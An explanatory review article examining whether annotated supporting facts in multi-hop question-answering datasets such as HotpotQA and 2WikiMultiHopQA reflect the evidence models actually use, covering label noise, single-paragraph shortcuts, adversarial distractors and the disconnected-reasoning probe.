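# Do human-annotated supporting facts reflect the evidence models use?

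## What are supporting facts, and how reliable are the labels?

Supporting facts are sentences that the annotators of a question-answering dataset marked as needed to reach and justify an answer. Such a dataset pairs questions with known answers and with text in which a reader can find them, and researchers use it to train and test language models. Researchers also compare the marked sentences with the text that a model, or a tool for explaining models, identifies as the basis of an answer, and they take a close match as a sign that the explanation is right. That inference relies on many assumptions about what the annotators' marks record.

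HotpotQA (2018) is a widely used dataset of this kind. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) reprint one of its questions with all the accompanying text. The question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala exists to protect. It comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and a crowd worker wrote it from two of them. One has three short sentences about the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first gives the reserve's location, the second gives its 1991 founding date and states that it protects the habitat of the bonobo, and the third gives its size. The other paragraph describes the bonobo, an endangered great ape, and includes its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", which is the answer.

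A reader following the intended route first has to recognise that the French name in the question and the English name in the paragraph refer to the same reserve. The reader then finds the word "bonobo", which the question never uses, in the reserve's paragraph, and finds the older name in the bonobo paragraph. Each such step is a hop, and a multi-hop question is one whose author meant readers to connect facts from two or more passages. The two paragraphs are the question's gold evidence, which means any sentences, paragraphs or documents that a dataset's makers labelled as correct evidence. The other eight are distractors, which are passages in the context outside the gold evidence.

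### Where the labels come from

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) designed *HotpotQA* to contain questions that require reasoning over more than one document. They started from the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles. If the article on a nature reserve links to the article on the bonobo, the bonobo can serve as a bridge, because one paragraph identifies it and the other supplies a further fact about it. Many links are unsuitable because the two articles have little else in common, as when an article links to a country, so the researchers used only bridge pages they had picked by hand. They showed both opening paragraphs to a crowd worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who wrote a question that called for both and marked the sentences that determine the answer as supporting facts.

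The researchers aimed to collect about three quarters of the questions in this way. For the rest, workers saw two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things and wrote a question comparing them, such as which of two basketball players had played for more teams. The researchers included some yes-or-no questions because other comparison questions can sometimes be answered from one paragraph. For example, a reader with only the Iron Maiden paragraph can tell whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, but needs both bands' paragraphs to tell whether they are from the same country. The finished dataset has 112,779 questions.

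The dataset comes in two settings. For the distractor setting, its makers ran each question through a search method that scores overlap in words and word pairs, then mixed eight of the resulting paragraphs with the two gold ones. For the bonobo question, the search returned mostly French and Caribbean nature reserves, along with a wildlife refuge in Louisiana and an islet inhabited only by goats. Only one of the ten paragraphs comes from an article about an animal, so a reader can find the answer by looking for that paragraph. Min and colleagues used this shortcut as the starting point for a wider study of questions that can be answered from a single paragraph. In the full-Wikipedia setting, a system receives the question and the opening paragraphs of all the articles, more than five million, with no sign of which are gold.

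Yang and colleagues score a system on its answer, on its choice of supporting facts, and on both together. Exact match gives credit only for a perfect result, while F1 gives partial credit. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's output that is correct) and recall (the share of the correct material that the system returned). Suppose the gold sentences for the bonobo question are the one on the reserve's purpose and the one that opens the bonobo paragraph. A system answers "chimpanzee" and names only the bonobo sentence. Its single word is right, so answer precision is 1, but the gold answer has two words, so recall is 0.5 and answer F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. Support F1 is also 0.67, since the system found one of the two gold sentences and added no wrong one. The joint score multiplies the two precisions (1 × 1 = 1) and the two recalls (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) before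 taking the harmonic mean, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. These scores don't measure how the system arrived at its answer.

2WikiMultiHopQA, a later dataset of 192,606 questions, gets its evidence without annotators. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the questions from templates and took the evidence from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter. Its evidence is two triples, which state that the 7th Earl's father is the 6th Earl and that the 6th Earl's father is the 5th. The researchers also labelled sentences, using a program that matched names. It searched the Wikipedia summary of each triple's subject and labelled the first sentence that mentions the object.

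### Three claims in one label

A label on a sentence can mean more than one thing, and the papers that introduced these datasets switch between meanings. Yang and colleagues describe supporting facts in one place as necessary to arrive at the answer and in another as what the workers used to answer. They propose testing a model's "explainability" by comparing the sentences it predicts with the workers' choices. Ho and colleagues go further and define the prediction task as finding the sentences "that a model used". These descriptions involve three separate claims: that the text supports the answer, that the model's answer depends on the text, and that the model's computation used it.

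A passage supports a statement if it gives good grounds for the statement, whether or not any model used the passage. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) formally defines an answer to a multi-hop question as one that a set of more than one passage entails, and the definition doesn't mention models. The two bonobo paragraphs would support "pygmy chimpanzee" even if every language model got the question wrong.

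Supporting facts support the answer as a set, and a single one may not support it alone. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports that 58% of HotpotQA's gold paragraphs contain the answer string, and that 502 of 700 questions have exactly one gold paragraph that does. The other paragraph, like the one on the Lomako reserve, supplies only the bridge. The paper also tests an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, by having it check the correct answer against single paragraphs. The model separated gold paragraphs from the rest only weakly, scoring 0.68 for those containing the answer and 0.65 for bridge-only ones, where 0.5 is chance. The statement being checked depends on both paragraphs, so neither entails it alone.

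Whether an answer depends on a supporting fact is specific to the model. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs in different languages, distinguish an annotated chain of evidence from a necessary one and test for the difference. The model first answers from all the supporting facts, then answers again without the facts for one hop. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the result is the first score minus the second. If a model says "pygmy chimpanzee" with both paragraphs and fails without the one on the reserve, the result is 1, and that paragraph was necessary for that model. If it succeeds both times, the result is 0. The model may have known the answer from training (its parametric memory), so Barati and colleagues treat necessity as dependent on the model. Evidence is sufficient if the model still gives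 the answer with that evidence alone.

Use is harder to establish than dependence. A model used the sentence about the reserve if information from that sentence passed through its computation into the answer. A model can use a sentence without depending on it. For example, it might take "bonobo" from the reserve's paragraph, as the question's author intended, but give the same answer after someone deletes the paragraph, because it could also get the answer from memory or from the lone animal paragraph. The deletion test would then return 0 for a sentence that the model used.

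An attribution method identifies the parts of the input that supposedly produced an output, for instance by scoring each of the ten paragraphs. A citation is a pointer to a source that the model attaches to a statement in its answer. An attribution or citation is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Suppose a model answered the bonobo question by finding the only paragraph about an animal. An attribution that puts all its weight on the bonobo paragraph is then faithful, although a person would find it incomplete. An attribution that highlights both gold paragraphs is plausible but unfaithful, and it gets the better support score.

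In *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2021) noted that many systems at the time used one component to produce the answer and an additional classifier to pick out the supporting sentences. They saw no evidence that the classifier's choices reflected the reasoning behind the answer, so they did not count those choices as faithful.

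### The labels as records of support

Crowd workers marked the supporting sentences in HotpotQA without any model involved, so the labels can only record a person's view of what supports the answer. They are fairly reliable for that purpose, with some specific weaknesses.

Yang and colleagues measured agreement on 1,000 questions. At least three more workers answered each question and marked its supporting facts, and the researchers scored the original worker against whichever new worker matched best. The original workers' F1 was 91.4 for answers alone and 82.6 for answers and supporting facts jointly. Both the answer and the set of sentences matched exactly for only 52.3% of questions. That share rose to 84.6% when the researchers used the most favourable comparison between any worker and the others. They read this as high agreement, but noted that workers agreed less about supporting facts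 than about answers, perhaps because choosing supporting facts is more subjective. Using the best match inflates all of these figures.

High partial scores beside a much lower exact match suggest that annotators agree on the main evidence but differ on which other sentences to include. In the bonobo question, for example, the sentence on the reserve's purpose begins with "It". One careful annotator will also mark the preceding sentence, where the reader learns what "It" refers to, and another will leave it out. Neither is wrong, but a system that copies one annotator perfectly will lose points against the other. Differences of a few points in support F1 between two attribution methods may therefore reflect only annotators' habits.

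Training annotators helps but doesn't remove the problem. For *StepGap* (2026), two people with graduate-level training in language processing judged whether retrieved evidence supported each of 181 reasoning steps, after practicing on other steps. Their agreement on whether a step had a gap was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.43 for one type of gap, where the evidence concerns the right entity but doesn't establish the claim. *StepGap* reasonably attributes the low figure to having only nine such cases, but support labels depend on distinguishing evidence that establishes a claim from evidence that only concerns the same entity.

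Automatic labels have the same problem. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, but the matching Wikipedia sentence describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation, which includes his name without stating that they were married. Ho and colleagues filtered out as many such cases as they could, then checked 100 training examples by hand and still found eight in which the sentence did not match the Wikidata triple. A more recent paper, *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), suggests that the problem is general. It tests a small predictor trained to identify whether each hop of a question had the fact it needed. The predictor's accuracy was 54.7% with labels made by searching for the intermediate answer's string, and 63.6% with labels from a language model acting as judge. This evidence is indirect because it measures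 the predictor rather than the labels themselves, but it is consistent with the hand check.

Ho and colleagues asked graduate students to pick out the supporting sentences for 100 questions, and the students' choices matched the automatic labels with an average F1 of 92.6. Agreement on the triples was lower, at 75.6. The researchers suspect this is mainly because a person in Wikidata can have several names and the label includes only one.

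HotpotQA has errors of a different kind. Its creators estimated from a sample of 100 development and test questions that 6% can be answered from one of the two paragraphs and 2% have no answer in the text. Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions and found that 8% were plainly single-hop and another 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. One of the single-hop questions is about the release date of an album by the band Poison, which a single sentence gives. If an annotator marked sentences in both paragraphs of a single-hop question, some of the marked text isn't needed to answer it.

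The training data have more of these single-paragraph questions. Yang and colleagues noticed that some of their most productive workers wrote mainly this kind. They moved 18,089 questions, 16% of the dataset, into a subset called train-easy, which remains part of the default training data. The bonuses may have encouraged such questions, since one scheme rewarded the workers who had written the most questions and the other rewarded questions per hour.

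Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They found issues with up to 30% of examples in the reading-comprehension sets, which include HotpotQA. Most of these were questions so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers, so the figure is of little use for judging evidence labels. Open-ended questions do affect tests that delete a labelled sentence and check whether the answer is still correct, because a different but acceptable answer will look like a failure.

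In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) built contexts for 1,000 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-hop factual questions. Each context contained all the gold passages plus two passages without the answer. In an audit of 200 contexts, 4% were judged insufficient to answer the question. The other 96% includes both "sufficient" and "borderline" contexts, so the share that was clearly sufficient is lower, but unknown. An automatic check had already found a gold answer string in all 1,000 contexts, which is another sign that a context can contain the answer string without being sufficient.

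The best evidence of this kind for the sentence labels comes from Yang and colleagues' 2018 baseline, which had an answer F1 of 58.3 with all ten paragraphs, 63.6 with the two gold paragraphs and 67.0 with the supporting sentences alone. If the workers had regularly left out something essential, the score should have dropped when the model was given only the supporting sentences. That model was weak by today's standards and could exploit hints, so the result supports the labels only on average.

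By contrast, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) found HotpotQA's sentence labels "too noisy" for their experiment in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*. They wanted to remove part of the gold evidence from each context and label what remained as insufficient. A footnote explains that they used the paragraph labels instead, but gives no rate for the noise. If a worker marked one sentence and overlooked another in the same paragraph that states the same fact, deleting only the marked sentence would leave a context that still answers the question but is labelled insufficient. Removing the whole paragraph would remove both sentences. Noise that is tolerable in a score averaged over thousands of questions can therefore spoil an experiment that deletes sentences one at a time. Setiawan's audit concerns whole passages, so it doesn't address this objection.

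### Evidence that nobody labelled

Workers who wrote HotpotQA questions saw two paragraphs for each question, so they could not label a third paragraph elsewhere in Wikipedia that would have supported the answer equally well. Mavi and colleagues use the example of a question asking who was president of the United States in the year World War II began. The intended evidence is one passage that dates the war and another that says who was president in 1939, but a single unlabeled passage may contain all the information needed.

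Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, measured how often relevant passages go unlabelled in data for training search systems. Each HotpotQA question there comes with its two gold passages and about 20 "hard negatives", passages that resemble the question but that the training treats as irrelevant. GPT-4o mini, a cheap language model, flagged 11,268 of 84,516 questions as having at least one relevant negative. The stronger GPT-4o re-examined the flagged questions and upheld 4,756, or 5.6% of all questions. One upheld passage, about an attraction called Splash Works, helps answer its question just as the labelled text does.

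Thakur and colleagues compared both judges with human annotators on 670 question-passage pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators clearly better than the cheaper model did, so its 5.6% is more reliable than the 13.3% from the first pass. The 5.6% could still be too low, because GPT-4o did not check the questions that the cheaper model had marked as clean. It could also be too high for our purpose, because a passage may be relevant to one hop without being able to replace the gold evidence. This rate is much lower than that of Natural Questions, which was about a third under the same procedure. HotpotQA's rate would probably be lower among the original dataset's eight distractors than among 20 hard negatives, and higher across all of Wikipedia.

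Duplication can also occur within the gold evidence. The counts in *Verification Without Sufficiency* imply that roughly 155 of its 700 HotpotQA questions have the answer string in both gold paragraphs. In some of these, a model could take the answer from either paragraph, and the labels don't show which one it used.

Alternative routes also affect the scoring of whole chains. *ConRAG* (2026) describes a system that returns a chain of links from the question's starting point to the answer. Its evaluation on 2WikiMultiHopQA and on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset composed from simpler questions, accepts only the gold chain. In one tally of 1,000 questions, the system reproduced at least one gold link for 380, gave no chain for 403, and found a gold link under a different name for 52. For another 127 (12.7%), it may have followed a different, valid route, but all were scored as errors. The true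 number of valid routes among these is at most 127, because the count was made before degenerate chains were removed and the rest were checked blind against the retrieved documents. Missing evidence accounts for far more of this system's errors than unfair scoring does. Still, when a model takes a valid route that the annotators never saw, an attribution method that correctly reports that route will be marked wrong.

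## Can questions written for two paragraphs be answered from one?

According to HotpotQA's labels, a reader needs two paragraphs to answer the bonobo question. In 2019 three research groups tested whether labels like these are right across the dataset by looking for shortcuts, ways to reach the right answer that skip at least one of the intended steps. All three found that a system can often answer correctly without one of the labelled paragraphs. The systems they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the same questions, paragraphs and labels to grade newer ones.

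### A system that reads one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built a system that cannot connect two paragraphs and measured how well it did on HotpotQA. The system passes the question and a single paragraph together through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to produce a vector for every word. A small classifier turns those vectors into four scores. Three rate the possible forms of answer, which are a span of text from the paragraph, "yes", and "no". The fourth, called "empty", rates how likely it is that the paragraph holds no answer. A separate component picks the best span by choosing a start word and an end word.

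The system repeats this for all ten paragraphs and keeps only the one with the lowest empty score. It then outputs that paragraph's highest-scoring answer, which can be the span, "yes" or "no". In training, the target for the empty score was 0 for a paragraph containing the answer and 1 for any other, so the system learned to recognise paragraphs that look as if they answer the question. On the bonobo question, it can't use the reserve's paragraph to identify the animal. At best, it can select the only paragraph that gives an animal's former name.

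This system scored 67.08 F1. The five strongest other systems that Min and colleagues list from the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored between 66.71 and 69.76. The single-paragraph score comes from the validation questions and the other scores from a hidden test set, but this probably matters little, because the scores of HotpotQA's original baseline on the two sets were within a point of each other. F1 gives partial credit and a system can guess at yes-or-no questions, so an average of 67 doesn't mean that 67% of the questions can be answered from one paragraph. Still, reading paragraphs together seems to have added less than three points to the scores of the best systems of the time.

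The single-paragraph system did worse in the full-Wikipedia setting, scoring 38.40, about ten points below the best system on the list. Much of that loss came from the search step, which ranked paragraphs by the words they share with the question. The bonobo question shares almost none with the bonobo paragraph, so the search didn't retrieve it. Retrieving 500 paragraphs instead of ten raised the score only to 39.12, but adding the two gold paragraphs to those 500 raised it to 53.12. A system that can't connect paragraphs could thus still find many answers among hundreds of wrong paragraphs, as long as the right one was included.

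### Why one paragraph is often enough

Min and colleagues also gave bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. One group answered 200 questions with all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. A different group answered the same questions with only the gold paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors, and scored 82.06. Some of the five-point difference could come from having different people in each group, and some students may have used general knowledge in place of the missing gold paragraph. Even so, students could usually answer without a paragraph labeled as necessary.

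To find out why, the researchers went through 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. One of these asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor. The distractor paragraphs describe other universities, so the reader has to find out which one employed Hefferline before looking up its city.

Another 35 questions had weak distractors. Most of them can be answered by entity-type matching, in which a reader works out what kind of thing the question asks for and picks the only candidate of that kind. One asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the reader doesn't need to know who was in the film. The bonobo question can be answered the same way. These questions may need both paragraphs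 when the context is all of Wikipedia, which includes many actresses with government posts and many animals.

Twenty-six questions had redundant conditions, meaning they described their target in more detail than necessary. One asks about the American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so a reader who finds the founder's name can ignore the nationality and the shipbuilding, along with the paragraph that confirms them. Better distractors wouldn't help, because the shortcut comes from the wording of the question.

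The other 12 questions are the plainly single-hop ones, like the one about Poison's album, and those with faulty answers. In total, 69 of the 100 questions can be answered from one paragraph. That figure rests on one team's judgment, and with a sample this small the true share could easily be nine points higher or lower. Even so, it is far above the 6% that HotpotQA's creators estimated from their own sample. Their estimate is close to the 8% of questions that are plainly single-hop, and the rest of the difference comes from weak distractors and clues in the question.

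For these 69 questions, the labelled sentences in the bridge paragraph can be perfectly good support and still be unnecessary.

Min and colleagues tested type matching more directly by cutting each question to five tokens (roughly, words), beginning with the question word. They took the idea from *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), which gave systems only the first few tokens of each question. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which no longer mentions the animal or the reserve. The single-paragraph system's F1 fell from 67.08 to 52.13, so it kept more than three quarters of its score even though the questions had lost most of their content. It probably could not have followed the intended route to those answers, because the cut had often removed the starting point.

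### Matching words and guessing from a list

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, split the context more finely, into single sentences. Their sentence-factored models score each sentence against the question separately, then choose one. The simple version turns the question and the sentence into vectors and compares them. A stronger version, Factored BiDAF, first compares the individual words of the question with those of the sentence. The models output only the chosen sentence, which counts as correct if it contains the answer.

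The test used HotpotQA and WikiHop, a multi-hop dataset where each question consists of a relation and an entity and comes with a list of candidate answers. It also included SQuAD for comparison, where few questions need more than one hop. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a sentence containing the answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | WikiHop | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
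| Factored BiDAF | 57.2 | 66.1 | 88.0 |
| Simple factored model | 45.4 | 60.9 | 70.0 |
| Random sentence | 5.4 | 6.5 | 22.1 |

Chen and Durrett conclude that more than half the questions in both multi-hop datasets don't require multi-hop reasoning. That is a little too strong for HotpotQA, because finding the right sentence is easier than answering the question. A sentence may contain several plausible answers, and choosing between them may require the other paragraph. Chen and Durrett acknowledge this, but think such cases are a minority. The gap between HotpotQA's 57.2 and SQuAD's 88.0 also suggests that a reader limited to single sentences can't answer many HotpotQA questions.

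In one of their examples, a system can skip the bridge by matching words. The question says that the Oberoi family is part of a hotel company and asks which city the company's head office is in. A reader is supposed to learn first that the family is behind The Oberoi Group, then look up the group's head office. But the sentence with the answer says that The Oberoi Group "is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which repeats so much of the question that a system can find it without using the sentence about the family.

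Chen and Durrett also tested a "no context" model that sees only the question and the candidate answers. On WikiHop it chose correctly 59.70% of the time, while three published systems that read the documents scored 56.00%, 62.80% and 64.80%. The list of candidates often reveals the answer. For a question about the employer of someone called Navarro, the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only candidate that could employ anyone.

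HotpotQA has no candidate lists, so the researchers made a multiple-choice version by mixing each answer with nine entities picked at random from the paragraphs. The no-context model scored 68.01% on it, and two models that also read the paragraphs scored only slightly higher, at 68.75% and 70.01%. These results reflect the multiple-choice format more than HotpotQA itself, because random candidates are often of the wrong type and picking the answer from running text is much harder. *MuSiQue* (2021) reports that a question-only model scored 19.6 F1 on HotpotQA in its usual form, so models do need the text, even for questions they can answer from one of the two labelled paragraphs.

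### False answers planted in the context

The systems described so far could not connect two paragraphs, but Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested models that could read the whole context. They read 50 bridge questions and found that a reader could answer 26 of them by matching a few keywords. They then wrote a program to add a second keyword match that leads to a wrong answer.

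One question is about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. One gold paragraph names the employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other places its headquarters in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can search for that word and ignore the singer. The program copies the paragraph about the company and changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi", a word with a similar vector. It also replaces the company's name with a title taken at random from another article, because otherwise the context would contain two contradictory answers to the full question. The copy now describes a firm called "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" with headquarters in Delhi. A model that connects the two gold paragraphs still gets Mumbai, because Warrier never worked at the invented firm, but searching only for a headquarters now turns up two.

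A model might learn to ignore the fakes because nothing else in the context mentions their odd titles. To prevent this, the program adds a real paragraph mentioning the borrowed title for each fake. Each added paragraph replaces a distractor, so the number of paragraphs stays the same. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 examples and found none in which a fake contradicted the correct answer.

The scores here are exact match because the fake answers often share words with the real ones, which would earn them partial credit under F1. The baseline, a model close to the best at the time, scored 42.32 on the ordinary questions and 26.67 when fake paragraphs were added. In 96.3% of the cases where the fake paragraphs turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer included text from one of them. So the model was following keywords, not simply struggling with unfamiliar input.

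Training on HotpotQA's sentence labels made this baseline more robust. With the fake paragraphs, it scored 34.00 when trained to predict the supporting facts as well as the answer, seven points more than when trained only to answer. Jiang and Bansal think that having to find the evidence for the first hop encouraged the model to use it. That would support the labels, but adding the same training to a model they had designed to work in two hops lowered its score from 34.71 to 32.30.

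A model that answers a question correctly despite the fakes hasn't necessarily connected two paragraphs. One such question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. A single paragraph says that *The Babadook* was her debut and names its producers, so the model doesn't need a second paragraph.

Later language models were not misled by these particular distractors. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave 2,000 of Jiang and Bansal's examples to two Llama-2 models and Mixtral, and none scored lower than on the original questions. But Llama-2-13B could still answer some questions without both paragraphs. It scored 44.2 F1 on a test set with the bridging paragraph removed, against 68.7 on intact questions. Bhuiya and colleagues also wrote distractors that form a complete false chain, with a fake bridge leading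 to a fake answer. These lowered the newer models' scores, with GPT-3.5 falling from 77.2 to 52.7 F1.

The labels still overstate what models need. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took HotpotQA questions that three current models had answered correctly and removed the labelled evidence one hop at a time. On average, the models then failed to give the right answer only 16.6% of the time.

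### Can better distractors or better questions close the gap?

Min and colleagues tested whether stronger distractors would make the questions harder to answer from one paragraph. For each question, they collected 50 paragraphs using the original search method, then kept the eight that their single-paragraph system ranked as most likely to contain an answer. The system's score dropped from 67.08 to 46.84. When they allowed only paragraphs about the same type of entity as the gold ones, it dropped to 40.73.

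They then retrained the system, which still read one paragraph at a time, on contexts built the same way. Its score with the stronger distractors rose back to 60.10 (58.42 with the matching types). So most of the drop had come from a change in the distractors that the system could learn to handle, not from a need to connect two paragraphs. A large drop on an adversarial test can be mistaken for proof that the shortcuts are gone. The recovery was partial, since the retrained system still scored about seven points below the original 67.08.

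Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues sorted them with a set of rules and put 45% in a class that always needs both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Their system scored 54.46 F1 on these, which is close to chance because most comparison questions have two possible answers. Another 36% need both paragraphs only if the first one doesn't settle the answer. Asked whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines, a reader can stop after learning that one of them isn't, but must otherwise check the other. The system scored 56.16 on this class. It did clearly better than chance only on the 17% that one paragraph can always settle, where it scored 70.54. The labels on both paragraphs therefore probably mark evidence that a reader needs for most comparison questions, but comparison questions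 make up only about a fifth of the development set.

Ho and colleagues tried to keep questions that one paragraph could answer out of 2WikiMultiHopQA. They discarded templates for comparisons that could be settled from one paragraph, and for bridge questions they required that the first paragraph not mention the answer. They then tested a single-paragraph BERT system, which scored 64.6 F1 on HotpotQA and 55.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They take the 8.7-point difference as a sign that many of their questions need more than one hop.

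That comparison overstates the new dataset's advantage. Ho and colleagues had already used a single-hop model, which averaged 86.7 F1 over the whole collection, to divide their data. They put the 154,878 questions it solved, out of 192,606, into the training set and drew the development and test sets from the rest, so a low single-hop score on those sets is partly a result of the selection. The advantage was also smaller with stronger models. In *MuSiQue*, a one-paragraph model scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a gap of 4.7. The same kind of model scored only 32.0 on MuSiQue's own questions, which its makers had filtered to reduce shortcuts.

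*MuSiQue* also reports that a model given the paragraphs but not the question identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6 on HotpotQA and 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. This is likely because the supporting paragraphs are related to each other and the distractors mostly aren't. An attribution tool could exploit the same pattern and agree well with the labels without using any information about the question or how a model answered it.

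### Available shortcuts and the route a model takes

Min and colleagues, like Chen and Durrett, trained models that could see only part of the input. Such a partial-input baseline measures how much of the task can be solved from that part alone, but it is weak evidence of what a different model uses when it sees the full input. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) make this point about language tasks in general in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They note that the baseline finds correlations in a dataset but doesn't show whether a full-input model relies on them.

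A model can use its full input even when part of it is enough to guess the answer. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, the context. Models can often guess the label from the second sentence alone. Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that simple models already got right and changed only the context, so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the context would have kept its old answer and been wrong. A model trained on the full input got between 75% and 90% right for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% for the other. It therefore used the context most of the time, even though it could have learned from its training data to guess labels without it.

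Elazar and colleagues ran a broader test on ten datasets, replacing part of the input with the same part of an unrelated example. They found that some models relied on the shortcut and others didn't, depending mainly on the dataset. Neither paper covers multi-hop questions, so their results don't show how often a HotpotQA model answers without using the bridge.

A low score on a partial-input test is also limited in what it can show. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes easy patterns that appear only in the full input, so a baseline given only one part will miss them. The comparison questions that the single-paragraph system failed on could contain such patterns. A model with both paragraphs may also use disconnected reasoning, combining results from separate parts of the evidence without using one part to interpret another.

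Jiang and Bansal came closest to showing directly that a model takes the shortcut, because their model had every paragraph available and still followed the keywords to the fakes. Their result is limited to that model and those questions, and the Llama-2 models behaved differently on the same material. A model that reads all ten paragraphs of the bonobo question might look for the only animal or follow the reserve to the bonobo, and it would give the same answer either way.

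## If a model names the supporting facts, did it combine them to answer?

A model's list of supporting facts seemed to show how it had reached its answer. On the bonobo question, a model that had only looked for an animal would have no reason to name sentences from the reserve's paragraph, so one that named sentences from both paragraphs had apparently followed the bridge between them. Mavi and colleagues write in their survey that a model that must output its chain of evidence "has to also explain how it reached the answer". They also repeat an argument by HotpotQA's creators that learning to find the evidence helps a model learn to answer. That can be true even if the answer doesn't come from the evidence the model names, because training on one task can improve the parts of a network that both tasks share.

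Naming both supporting paragraphs doesn't show that a model combined them if it can find each one separately. This would be easy for the bonobo question, because one paragraph is about the Lomako reserve, whose name appears in the question, and the other is the only paragraph about an animal. Trivedi and colleagues developed a way to measure how well any model can succeed by finding the paragraphs separately.

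### Splitting the evidence in two

Their example question asks which country gained independence when the Cold War began. One fact in the context dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says India became independent in 1947. A careful reader uses the year in the first fact to find the second. But a model can find each fact separately without comparing the years, because only one fact mentions the Cold War and only one mentions a country becoming independent at a stated time. It will then answer "India", name both facts, and get full marks for the answer and the supporting facts.

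Trivedi and colleagues define this disconnected reasoning by what a model can do with incomplete contexts. They split the supporting facts in a question's context C into two non-empty, non-overlapping parts, A and B. The model gets the question in two separate runs, once with B removed from C and once with A removed. It cannot connect a fact in A with a fact in B in either run, because neither context contains facts from both parts. The model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning if, for at least one such split, a trivial combination of its two outputs gives the correct output for the original question.

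The trivial combination of the two runs depends on the task. For answers, it keeps the answer with the higher confidence score. For supporting facts, it takes the union of the two lists.

In the Cold War example, the first run leaves out the Cold War fact. The shortcut model still finds the only country with an independence date, so it returns "India" with a high score and names the India fact. The second run leaves out the India fact. The model names the Cold War fact and returns a low-scoring guess because the context contains no suitable country. The final answer is "India", which has the higher score, and the final set of supporting facts is the union of those named in the two runs. The answer and the supporting facts are both correct, although the model never received both facts in the same run.

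A set of n supporting facts can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, so a question with three facts has three splits. The probe uses the best score across all splits, because a model might properly connect two facts and guess the third. For HotpotQA, the researchers treated each gold paragraph as one fact, which leaves a single split.

To score a whole model, they take the lower of its F1 with the full context and its F1 after recombination for each question. The average of these lower scores is the part of the model's score that disconnected reasoning can account for, and they credit the rest to connected facts. If a model scores 1 on a question with the full context and 0.67 after recombination, 0.67 goes to disconnected reasoning and 0.33 to connected facts.

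### How much of the score survives the split

The researchers compared XLNet, a transformer language model from 2019, with their own version of HotpotQA's original baseline, an older recurrent network. XLNet's answer F1 was 71.9 and the baseline's was 60.2. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of XLNet's points, and the remaining 17.5 roughly matched the recurrent model's points from connecting facts. When the researchers scored answers and supporting paragraphs together, XLNet was 14 points ahead overall, but only 3 points ahead in the part of the score that required connecting facts.

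A model might do badly on the probe because the altered contexts are unfamiliar, which would make its reasoning look more connected than it is. The researchers therefore repeated the test after briefly training each model on 1% and then 5% of the probe's examples, and the results barely changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect facts across paragraphs. As expected, it scored almost the same on the probe as on the ordinary questions.

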